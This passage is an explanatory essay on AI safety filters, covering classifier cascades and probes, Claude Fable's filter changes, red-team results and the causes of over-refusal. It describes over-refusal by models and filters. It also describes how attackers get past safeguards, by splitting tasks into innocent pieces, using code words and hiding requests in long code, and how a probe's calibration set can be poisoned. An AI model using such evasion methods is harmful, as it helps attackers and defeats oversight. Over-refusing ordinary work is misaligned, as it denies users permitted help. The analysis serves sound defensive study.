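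Some suspicious users seem to care which model they get. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had sought help with making the chikungunya virus more harmful, and that the same people repeatedly tried to regain access to Claude. Their persistence suggests that they preferred Claude to the alternatives, but not that Claude would have helped them succeed. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic believes its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous biology, but says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

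When the inputs are this uncertain, a developer may prefer the mistake that is easier to undo. A blocked user can ask again after the filter improves, but the developer can't take back an answer already given to an attacker. Kaplan said that Anthropic could lower Opus 4's protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic said the alternative to launching with the broad filter was to delay the model by weeks or months, so launching with even an overly broad filter gave most users something useful sooner.

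Being able to reverse a decision helps only if the developer learns something before having to reverse it. In the invented example, the fraud filter prevents one case per 200 million requests. Running a billion requests without it would produce about five extra cases, which investigators might be able to trace. The catastrophe filter prevents one case per 20 billion requests. A year without it could easily pass without harm, and that would be almost no evidence that removing it was safe.

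A strict filter can be loosened later, but some of the harm it does in the meantime may be permanent. Users who leave may not come back, and an attacker may exploit a security flaw while the system's owner waits for permission to fix it. Being able to loosen a filter later is a good reason to start with a strict one on a new and dangerous capability, but a weak reason to keep it after the developer has stopped measuring the harm it does.

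### Lessons from safety engineering

Engineers have long balanced missed dangers against false alarms, but mostly in systems that fail by accident rather than under attack. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that an intelligent adversary exploits targets where vulnerability and consequences are both high, so the threat depends on the defences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warns that multiplying these three quantities can be a poor guide to spending on protection. The formula for a safety layer has the same weakness. A developer who removes a filter because few dangerous requests arrive may find that more arrive as soon as attackers notice.

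Industrial shutdown systems offer one way to reduce both kinds of error. Such a system stops a plant when its sensors detect danger, and engineers call it a spurious trip when a faulty sensor stops a healthy plant. Spurious trips cost production, and restarting a plant can be dangerous in itself, so engineers often let several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of dangers and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others:

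| Rule for stopping the plant | Missed dangers | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Filters that can each block a request alone follow the "either of two" rule. A developer that used three filters and blocked a request only when at least two flagged it could have far fewer false refusals than with a single filter and still miss fewer harmful requests.

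However, attackers search for disguises that defeat several filters, whereas the pressure in a boiler isn't chosen to fool its sensors. If two of three filters must agree to block a request, an attacker needs to defeat only two, rather than all three when any one can block alone. Voting therefore works better against random mistakes, such as blocks on ordinary coding, than against determined attackers. Stopping a plant also usually leaves it in a safe state, while refusing to repair a program leaves the flaw unfixed.

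Adding protection can even make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials deployed more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists the three mechanisms Sagan proposed: common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure; social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others; and overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simplified security system supported two of the three, including common-mode error. The simulation is only weak evidence about AI companies, but the mechanisms are plausible there. For example, the team that trains a model's refusals might take less care because it expects a classifier to catch what the model lets through.

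Overcompensation is harder to judge in the case of Fable, which Anthropic offers to the public because it has strong filters. The filters prevent harm compared with releasing Fable unfiltered, but compared with not releasing it at all, the filtered model adds both its benefits and whatever harm gets past the filters. The benefits may well outweigh that harm, but a developer who counts the benefits of a release in a filter's favor should also count the harm that still gets through against it.

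Sagan's warning applies to AI better than the lessons from industrial plants do, because he was already writing about intelligent attackers. The main difference is that someone attacking a chatbot can try thousands of prompts and learn from each refusal, while a group attacking a nuclear site can hardly rehearse on the real guards. The chatbot's attacker is therefore more likely to find a weakness that several filters share.

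Hospital staff who hear too many false or needless alarms can respond more slowly or miss real emergencies, a problem known as alarm fatigue. About 80% to 99% of hospital alerts are false or need no response, according to *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments*. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which some nurses switched off alarms or walked past them. Between 2009 and 2012, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related incidents, including 80 deaths, according to *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*.

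The people who review a filter's alerts get tired. For example, a filter might send reviewers 5,000 conversations, 10 of them dangerous, and the tired reviewers might recognise half of the dangerous ones. A narrower filter might send 1,000, 9 of them dangerous, and the reviewers might recognise 80% of those. The narrower filter flags one fewer dangerous conversation, but the reviewers stop about seven instead of five. Hospitals have shown that large reductions in alarms are possible. *Clinical Requirements of Future Patient Monitoring in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that alarm management has cut alarms by between 24% and 88.5% per unit.

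Unlike hospital patients, attackers may try to exhaust the people who review alerts. They can send many harmless requests that trigger alerts and hide a dangerous one among them. A hospital can also silence a type of alarm that is nearly always false without making the emergency it warns of more likely, but if an AI developer silences a type of alert and attackers find out, they will make their requests look like that type.

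Risk-risk analysis compares the danger a measure reduces with the dangers it creates. For a safety layer, the cost of a false refusal, c, should include any harm that follows from the refusal as well as the user's lost time. Suppose a cybersecurity filter prevents $50,000 of harm per million requests and makes 500 false refusals that cost $20 each in lost time. If 1 in 1,000 of those refusals also leaves a flaw open that leads to a $100,000 loss, the average cost of a false refusal rises to $120. The 500 refusals then cost $60,000, so the filter does more harm than it prevents.

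With accidental hazards, a developer could estimate the 1 in 1,000 figure from past records and expect it to stay about the same. But attackers look for flaws that others have failed to repair, and better AI models help them find those flaws faster. Blocking a defender can therefore become more harmful even if the filter hasn't changed.

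## Merging filters into fewer or cheaper ones

A developer whose filters block too many harmless requests or cost too much to run may be able to merge them without changing what they forbid. How much this helps depends on how the filters' decisions combine.

Suppose three filters each wrongly stop 0.2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, and any one of them can block. A harmless request gets through only if all three pass it, so together they stop

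1 − 0.998³ ≈ 0.6%

If the filters tend to make the same mistakes, the total is lower, and it falls to 0.2% if they make exactly the same ones.

Blocking only when two filters agree, just as some industrial plants stop only when their sensors agree, reduces false positives but misses more attacks. If each filter has a false positive rate of 0.002 and catches 90% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, the combined false positive rate is 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million, but together they catch only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks.

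A cascade avoids most of that loss by making the first filter far more sensitive. If the first filter flags 10% of all requests, including 99% of attacks, and passes only those to the second, the two together catch 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, of attacks. Only the second filter can block, so the cascade wrongly blocks no more than that filter's 0.2%. The second filter usually takes more compute, but it runs on only a tenth of the traffic.

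*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs that Anthropic built one after another, from two separate classifiers to a cascade that starts with a probe.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

The first design uses two classifiers. One, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, reads requests, and a smaller one reads answers. Either can block the exchange. Attackers beat this design by splitting the evidence between the request and the answer, for example by having the answer use code words like "food flavorings" that only the request explains.

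The second design replaces both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes. Code words no longer hide much, and the classifier can detect a question scattered through a program once the model starts to reassemble it. Testers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as with the first design. The refusal rate in production fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, perhaps partly because only one classifier could now block, but the two systems also guarded different models.

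The drawback was computing cost, which rose by 50% because the larger classifier now had to read the answers as well.

### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

The third design is a cascade of two exchange classifiers. Anthropic fine-tuned the second from the newer Haiku 4.5 and used a model about a third of that size for the first. It set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its recorded attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic on to the second stage. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per request, the cascade costs

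1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for 77% of that, because it has to read everything.

Compute use fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier alone reduced it threefold, so the cascade itself contributed a little less than a twofold reduction. A developer with old classifiers might save more compute by replacing the underlying model than by rearranging the filters.

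### A probe as the first stage

The final design's first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations, which adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the paper estimates that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

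The probe has to give a score at every token, since the system may need to stop an answer halfway. Anthropic made two changes to its training for this. The first averages the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. The second gives each position t in the text a weight in the training:

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

Here z(t) is the averaged raw score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant, which Anthropic set to 1. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. Equal weights would train the probe to give that sentence a middling score. The weights in this formula make low-scoring positions hardly count, so the probe can treat the shared beginning as harmless. They also make a confident false alarm count heavily, which is right because one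 alarm is enough to stop an answer.

When the probe's score passes its threshold, the system also runs a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of requests for a second check. Out of every 100,000 requests, the system would have refused 50, so it would have let through more than 99% of the roughly 5,500 that were flagged. The flag rate mainly determines how much compute the system uses, and is a poor guide to how many users it refuses. Running the second classifier on 5.5% of traffic takes about 0.055 units of compute per request, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which is consistent with the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports.

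| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack attempts | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

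An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The compute column sets the first design's overhead at 100, so the final design adds 3.5% of that overhead, not 3.5% of the compute needed to run the model. If the first design added about 23.7% to the model's compute, as the original constitutional classifiers did, the final one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic reports an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

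The final design refuses 14 more requests per 100,000 than the two-stage cascade. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, but it did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The first stage of the cascade could only pass a request on to the second, whereas in the final design the probe also supplies more than half of the final score. If the system blocks when the combined score z is above zero, and a chemistry student's question gets +3 from the probe and −2 from the classifier, then z is 1.65 − 0.90 = +0.75. The system blocks the question, though the classifier alone would have allowed it. Combining the scores can also catch an attack that the classifier misses, so a developer may accept the extra refusals. Differences in the guarded model and its users could also explain some or all of the increase.

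### How much the comparison shows

Anthropic says the new system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the old one's, down from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in the original study. When Anthropic rebuilt the old design for the new comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of production requests, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that. The rest of the 87% drop must come from something other than the merger, such as retrained classifiers, different thresholds or a different way of counting.

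The security figures rest on very few successful attacks. If the final design were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. This pooled result is better evidence that checking the request and answer together helps, but it doesn't show how the three newer designs compare with each other.

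The tests also differed between the four systems, which guarded three different models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the forbidden questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier, so the later designs may be stronger than their figures suggest.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final design after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though the experience with the cascade suggests that more skilled attackers might. All these tests were Anthropic's own and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

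### Rival and independent results

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much more like ordinary work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade in which a probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A version that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and they estimate that such a cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash. But the margins of error were wide, and the error rate depends on the chosen weights, which were 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. A developer who gave more weight to false alarms on security questions could rank the same systems differently.

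Probes had the most trouble with long prompts. When an attacker hid a harmful request in whole code repositories, a simple linear probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks. A version with a running average, which is closer to Anthropic's, missed under 2% but wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3.0% and wrongly flagged 1.2%, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Anthropic's comparison of probes with classifiers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about this problem.

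*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) also supports using a probe to escalate requests rather than block them on its own. In that paper, probes whose thresholds were set on other data blocked most of the harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones.

Many companies can't use a probe. *Exstill* (2026) notes that an app built on another provider's API has no access to the model's activations. Its developer can still put a small text filter in front of a larger one. For example, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which detects jailbreaks and similar attacks, has a 22-million-parameter version that takes about 19 milliseconds to check a short prompt.

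A text filter also keeps working when the model behind it changes, whereas a probe is tied to one version of the model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect on public models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update had moved the scores of harmless prompts across the threshold, but the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. In one other case, the rate fell by at least half, which made the probe more permissive than intended.

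The repair takes little work. The developer runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moves the threshold until 1% of them score above it. But someone has to protect that set from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with well-chosen harmful ones, the reset threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Testing whether a layer is redundant

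As the earlier example with two filters showed, a layer can look useless when the developer switches off only that layer. With more than two layers, the developer should also switch it off together with each neighbour in turn, to find out which of them it backs up. Take a system with a request filter, an answer filter and an exchange classifier. The table shows how many of 1,000 attacks succeed, with invented numbers:

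| | Request filter on | Request filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Both other layers on | 20 | 21 |
| Answer filter off | 23 | 24 |
| Exchange classifier off | 90 | 310 |

The request filter stops 220 extra attacks as a backup to the exchange classifier, but only one as a backup to the answer filter. If it also causes many false refusals, the developer might keep it on standby and start it automatically when the exchange classifier goes down. Standby helps with an outage, which the developer can detect, but not with a new jailbreak that nobody has noticed.

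Existing logs can help developers decide which layers to test first. A filter that blocks a request usually returns a fixed message, so its refusals are easy to separate from the model's own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated refusals this way for one text filter in front of two open-weight models. When the requests were disguised, the filter produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful request was in an image, which the filter couldn't read, it produced none. Its share rose to 99% only when it was given the plain request behind the disguise, which no filter in real use would have. Even a high share doesn't prove that a filter is needed, because the model might have refused the same requests without it, and the only way to find out is to switch the filter off.

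The developer also has to test attacks against all the layers running together, because separate tests don't reliably predict how well the layers work in combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training. Without the strongest safeguard, 57% of attacks got past the other six, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests. None of the four pairs they assembled stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

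False refusals were more common than the arithmetic at the start of this section would predict. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 81. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused with any single safeguard. Two of the seven changed the prompt or instructions the model received, which affected both the model's answers and the later checks. Removing one of these two could therefore prevent more false refusals than it causes when tested alone. The rates probably don't apply to current commercial systems.

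The same study shows the danger of relying on a single filter. In the first test, one classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%. In the second, a language model rewrote the request until it looked harmless, and 19% of attacks got through, although the attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who had seen only the first test might have removed the other six safeguards.

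Anthropic's final design has a similar weak point in its first stage. The probe alone judges about 94.5% of traffic, and if it misses an attack, the second classifier never runs. Anthropic also found that bugs in its infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. To catch such failures, a developer can regularly send known attacks through the live system and pass a small random sample of unflagged traffic to the second classifier. Sampling 0.5% of all traffic would increase that classifier's computing load by about a tenth. Real attacks are so rare that the sample would seldom contain one, but replaying known attacks would quickly reveal a probe that had stopped working.

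## Narrowing what a filter blocks

Merging filters can reduce costs and some false refusals, but it doesn't change which requests the rules forbid. To let the nurse's question through, a developer has to rewrite the rules behind the training examples and retrain the classifier.

### From blocked requests to new rules

The work starts with a sample of blocked requests. The developer sorts them by how much the answers would help attackers compared with everyone else. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it had trained Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to tell apart:

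| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests (attacks that a system's owner has requested), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
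| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The developer next rewrites the filter's rules. Suppose a biology filter follows the rule "block questions about poisons", which blocks the nurse's question. The developer could replace it with two narrower rules, one that allows questions about the toxic dose, symptoms and treatment of common medicines, and one that blocks questions about making or concealing a poison. Experts then review the draft. A clinician can point out routine questions that it would still block, and a weapons specialist a dangerous step that it would allow. A language model writes example requests for each rule, including pairs that differ in only a few words, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. Finally, the developer checks that the classifier still catches harmful requests, including disguised ones.

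Anthropic followed roughly these steps when it revised Fable 5's biology filter in August. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company before retraining.

The harmful examples need as much attention as the harmless ones, because a classifier trained only on new harmless examples may learn to let more of everything through. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, added versions that imitated the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks generated by its automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out largely on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible.

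A rule also has to depend on something that appears in the exchange. In July, Anthropic wanted to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, but a request to search a program looks the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. By September, the rule distinguished source code, which programmers write, from compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users receive. That distinction is far easier for a classifier to learn. It also tends to favour defenders, who usually have the source code, although some people have innocent reasons to search a binary.

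### Fable's filters from June to November

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, its filters blocked almost all biology and had an unusually large safety margin in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in under 5% of sessions.

The first change made the cybersecurity filter stricter. Before Fable 5 returned from its suspension on 1 July, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but also wrongly refuses more ordinary coding requests. Anthropic regarded what the technique had unlocked as routine defensive work within the safety margin.

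Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a narrower filter. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's classifiers triggered 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they allowed users to search source code for flaws. Anthropic had also avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so there was less to guard against.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the August change to the biology filter "a rewrite, not a removal". The revised filter reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

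Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions, but Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new model, so this is presumably the August reduction rather than a new one.

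In November, early testing of Fable 5.2 on three of Anthropic's products recorded about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, as Help Net Security reports. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks belonged to these two fields, the three percentages reveal how Fable 5.1's blocks were divided. With x as the cybersecurity share,

0.60x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.55

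which gives x = 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks were in cybersecurity, so the 55% average says little about biologists.

If the reductions can be multiplied, cybersecurity blocks would be at 0.40 × 0.40, or 16% of their earlier level, and biology blocks at 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%. If the share of sessions with a block fell in proportion from 5%, it would now be between about 0.5% and 0.8%. In June thezvi urged Anthropic to reach 1% and then 0.1%, so on this estimate Fable would have met the first target but not the second.

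That estimate is probably too optimistic. A session with many blocks stays in the count until every block is gone. The published reductions also measure different things, such as fallbacks in testing and interventions per session for some users. If the September comparison started from the stricter July filter, part of the 60% reduction only reversed July's increase.

### Why fewer blocks may not mean fewer errors

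Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 cybersecurity requests a day, under rules that forbid searching source code for flaws. The developer could reduce the total by 40% in three quite different ways (the counts are invented):

| | Harmful requests blocked | Source-code searches blocked | Routine coding requests blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 20 | 400 | 580 | 1,000 |
| New policy allows the searches | 20 | 0 | 580 | 600 |
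| More accurate classifier | 20 | 400 | 180 | 600 |
| Higher threshold | 12 | 240 | 348 | 600 |

Under the new policy, the classifier makes as many mistakes on routine coding as before, but they now account for 97% of its blocks, up from 58%. The policy helps people who search their own code, but it helps attackers equally. A more accurate classifier spares 400 programmers a day from mistaken blocks without helping attackers. Raising the threshold helps many legitimate users but also lets through eight harmful requests that the filter used to block. All three changes leave 600 blocks a day, so readers can't tell from the total which one the developer made.

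To separate these effects, the developer can run the old and new filters on the same requests and label each request under both sets of rules. Fewer blocks on requests that both sets allow indicate better accuracy. Fewer blocks on requests that only the new rules allow reflect the change of policy. A request that both sets forbid is a new miss if the old filter blocked it and the new one lets it through.

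The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 reflects changes in both accuracy and policy. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes it as a reduction in false positives, but also quotes Anthropic's explanation that it came partly from allowing the model to discover vulnerabilities. If the old filter was meant to block such a search, the block was not a classifier error.

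Evidence also suggests that the filters became more accurate. Anthropic tested them on purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding and responding to an attack, which Fable 5's rules were already intended to allow. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did. However, the sessions came from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose requests may differ from those of Fable users, and a language model classified the sessions as defensive.

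Anthropic says the revised policy helped reduce these mistakes too. This is probably because fixing a known flaw can look much like searching for a new one, and once the rules allowed both, the classifier no longer had to tell them apart.

August's reduction is harder to divide between a better classifier and a change in policy. Anthropic attributes it to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones, and dual-use research stayed blocked. But at launch the company had chosen to block almost all biology, so it intended to block even a question about a patient's lab results. Allowing that question required both a decision to shrink the safety margin and a classifier accurate enough to make that reasonably safe. Policy may have played a part again in November, since, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2 resemble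 those on Opus 5.5.

Narrowing a filter can still be a good policy if it gives attackers little. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Opus 5 already allowed searching source code for flaws, so allowing it on Fable 5.1 probably added little. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at turning flaws into attacks, gaining full control of 17 targets compared with 4, but Fable 5.1 still refused to do this.

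One weakness of this defence is that the comparison model is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had chosen to allow the searches there first. Another is that the gap between models can grow. An unnamed security firm reported, through Anthropic, that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. If Fable 5.2 still allows source-code searches, it may now give the public some of the help that Anthropic's July categories were meant to block.

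### Whether the narrower filters still stop attacks

Testing before the June launch found no universal jailbreak, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. July's figure of over 99% covers a single technique. In August, Anthropic described its check without giving a figure, saying that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology research. The classifier could therefore miss one harmful request in a thousand or one in ten. FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 dates from July, before Anthropic loosened the biology filter.

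Fable 5.1 came with much more evidence, nearly all of it about cybersecurity. In one of Anthropic's tests, a language model without safeguards acted as the attacker. It could call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, see which requests the filter blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. On a separate set of harmful examples, its classifiers reached the top of the scale. That is reassuring, but because the scores can't go any higher, the test can't show whether the filter has become weaker against harder requests.

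Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan extracted useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

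These results are good, but they come from a fairly small testing effort compared with the more than 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's probe-based biology and chemistry filter. They also reflect Anthropic's new rules. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic didn't count as a failure because its policy now permits both. Amazon's researchers had alarmed the government with something similar in June. A filter's results can look better just because the developer permits more, so a fair comparison scores both versions against the same fixed list of forbidden results.

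Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but testing a model is different from attacking its filters. Even equally robust filters may leave more risk if the model behind them is stronger. In an Anthropic test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced working exploits in 88.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%, so each jailbreak of the newer model could be more useful to an attacker.

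Outsiders need more than percentage reductions to judge how much protection Fable's users gave up for fewer blocks. They need to know what share of live requests each version blocks in each field, and what share of harmful requests it misses on a test that stays the same between versions. Anthropic charts block rates and detection rates for Fable 5.1 on its own cybersecurity test sets. Comparable figures for biology would be especially valuable, because a missed request there could do the most harm.

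### Starting broad without a timetable

Anthropic's estimate that refining the filters first would have delayed Fable by weeks or months was realistic, since the first large reduction in biology blocks came about two months after launch. thezvi defends starting with broad filters, arguing that users who fell back to Opus in 5% of cases would otherwise have had Opus all the time. This is a strong argument for a programmer who rarely triggered the filter. A biologist gained almost nothing from the early launch but lost little compared with a delay, since Opus was still available.

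The defence is weaker for people who relied on Fable and then lost it partway through a job. Constantin reports that harmless requests stopped some sessions mid-task. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic also gave these users no date by which to expect relief. At launch, it promised to reduce false positives "as quickly as we can", which was too vague for a hospital or software company to plan around. Anthropic did act on this promise by narrowing the filters repeatedly, but customers could only learn that afterwards.

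A developer can commit to publishing a filter's block and miss rates on a fixed schedule, and state in advance what results would justify narrowing the filter. This is safer than setting a fixed date for loosening it, because the replacement might not be ready by then. The miss rate matters because commercial pressure mostly favors loosening the filter. Customers complain when they are blocked, but an attacker who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), for example, presents its changes to the safeguards as a response to customer feedback.

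## Retraining a model to refuse less

A better filter won't help the nurse if the model itself refuses to answer her question. The developer then has to change the model's refusal training, either the examples it learns from or how its answers are scored during training.

### Why refusal training overshoots

In its simplest form, refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals. The model can also learn to link refusal to harmless features of those requests, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these features refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. In one of their examples, someone wants help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training can also link refusal to "can you help me" and "create a video", which appear in many ordinary requests.

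In a test of this explanation, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each harmful training request and kept the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original. Before refusal training, a variant of Llama 3 8B modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After refusal training that also included ordinary harmless examples, it refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of the most distant rewordings. The closer a harmless request was to the harmful training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

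Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's activations for ordinary test questions with its activations for the triggers. The questions that the model refused produced activations closer to those for the triggers than the questions it answered did. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results of the rewording test.

An obvious remedy is to add alarming but harmless requests, with proper answers, to the training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigate why a model may still refuse such requests afterwards. From each training example, the training procedure calculates a change to the model's weights that would make the desired answer more likely. Chen and colleagues measured how far the changes from harmful examples overlap with two others: the change that would make the model refuse a particular harmless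 prompt, and the change that would make it answer. For a small training step of size η,

change in preference for refusing = η × (overlap with refusing − overlap with answering)

The preference is the log probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the overlaps are 5 and 3 and η is 0.01. Each step then adds 0.02 to the preference, so 50 steps multiply the odds of a refusal by e, about 2.7, even though no example trained the model to refuse this prompt.

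In Llama 2 7B, the harmful examples overlapped more with refusing. The weight changes they produced also resembled each other and so added up, while those from harmless examples pointed in many directions. Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's activations layer by layer. Harmful requests and harmless requests that sounded alarming formed distinct groups at layer 13 and increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The model may therefore detect the difference and then partly lose it, although a plot that compresses thousands of numbers into a few dimensions can hide differences that remain.

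### Changing the training examples

Xue and colleagues repair the problem by adding the harmless versions of the harmful requests to the training data, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. These are averages over their test sets for the Llama 3 variant:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
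|---|---|---|
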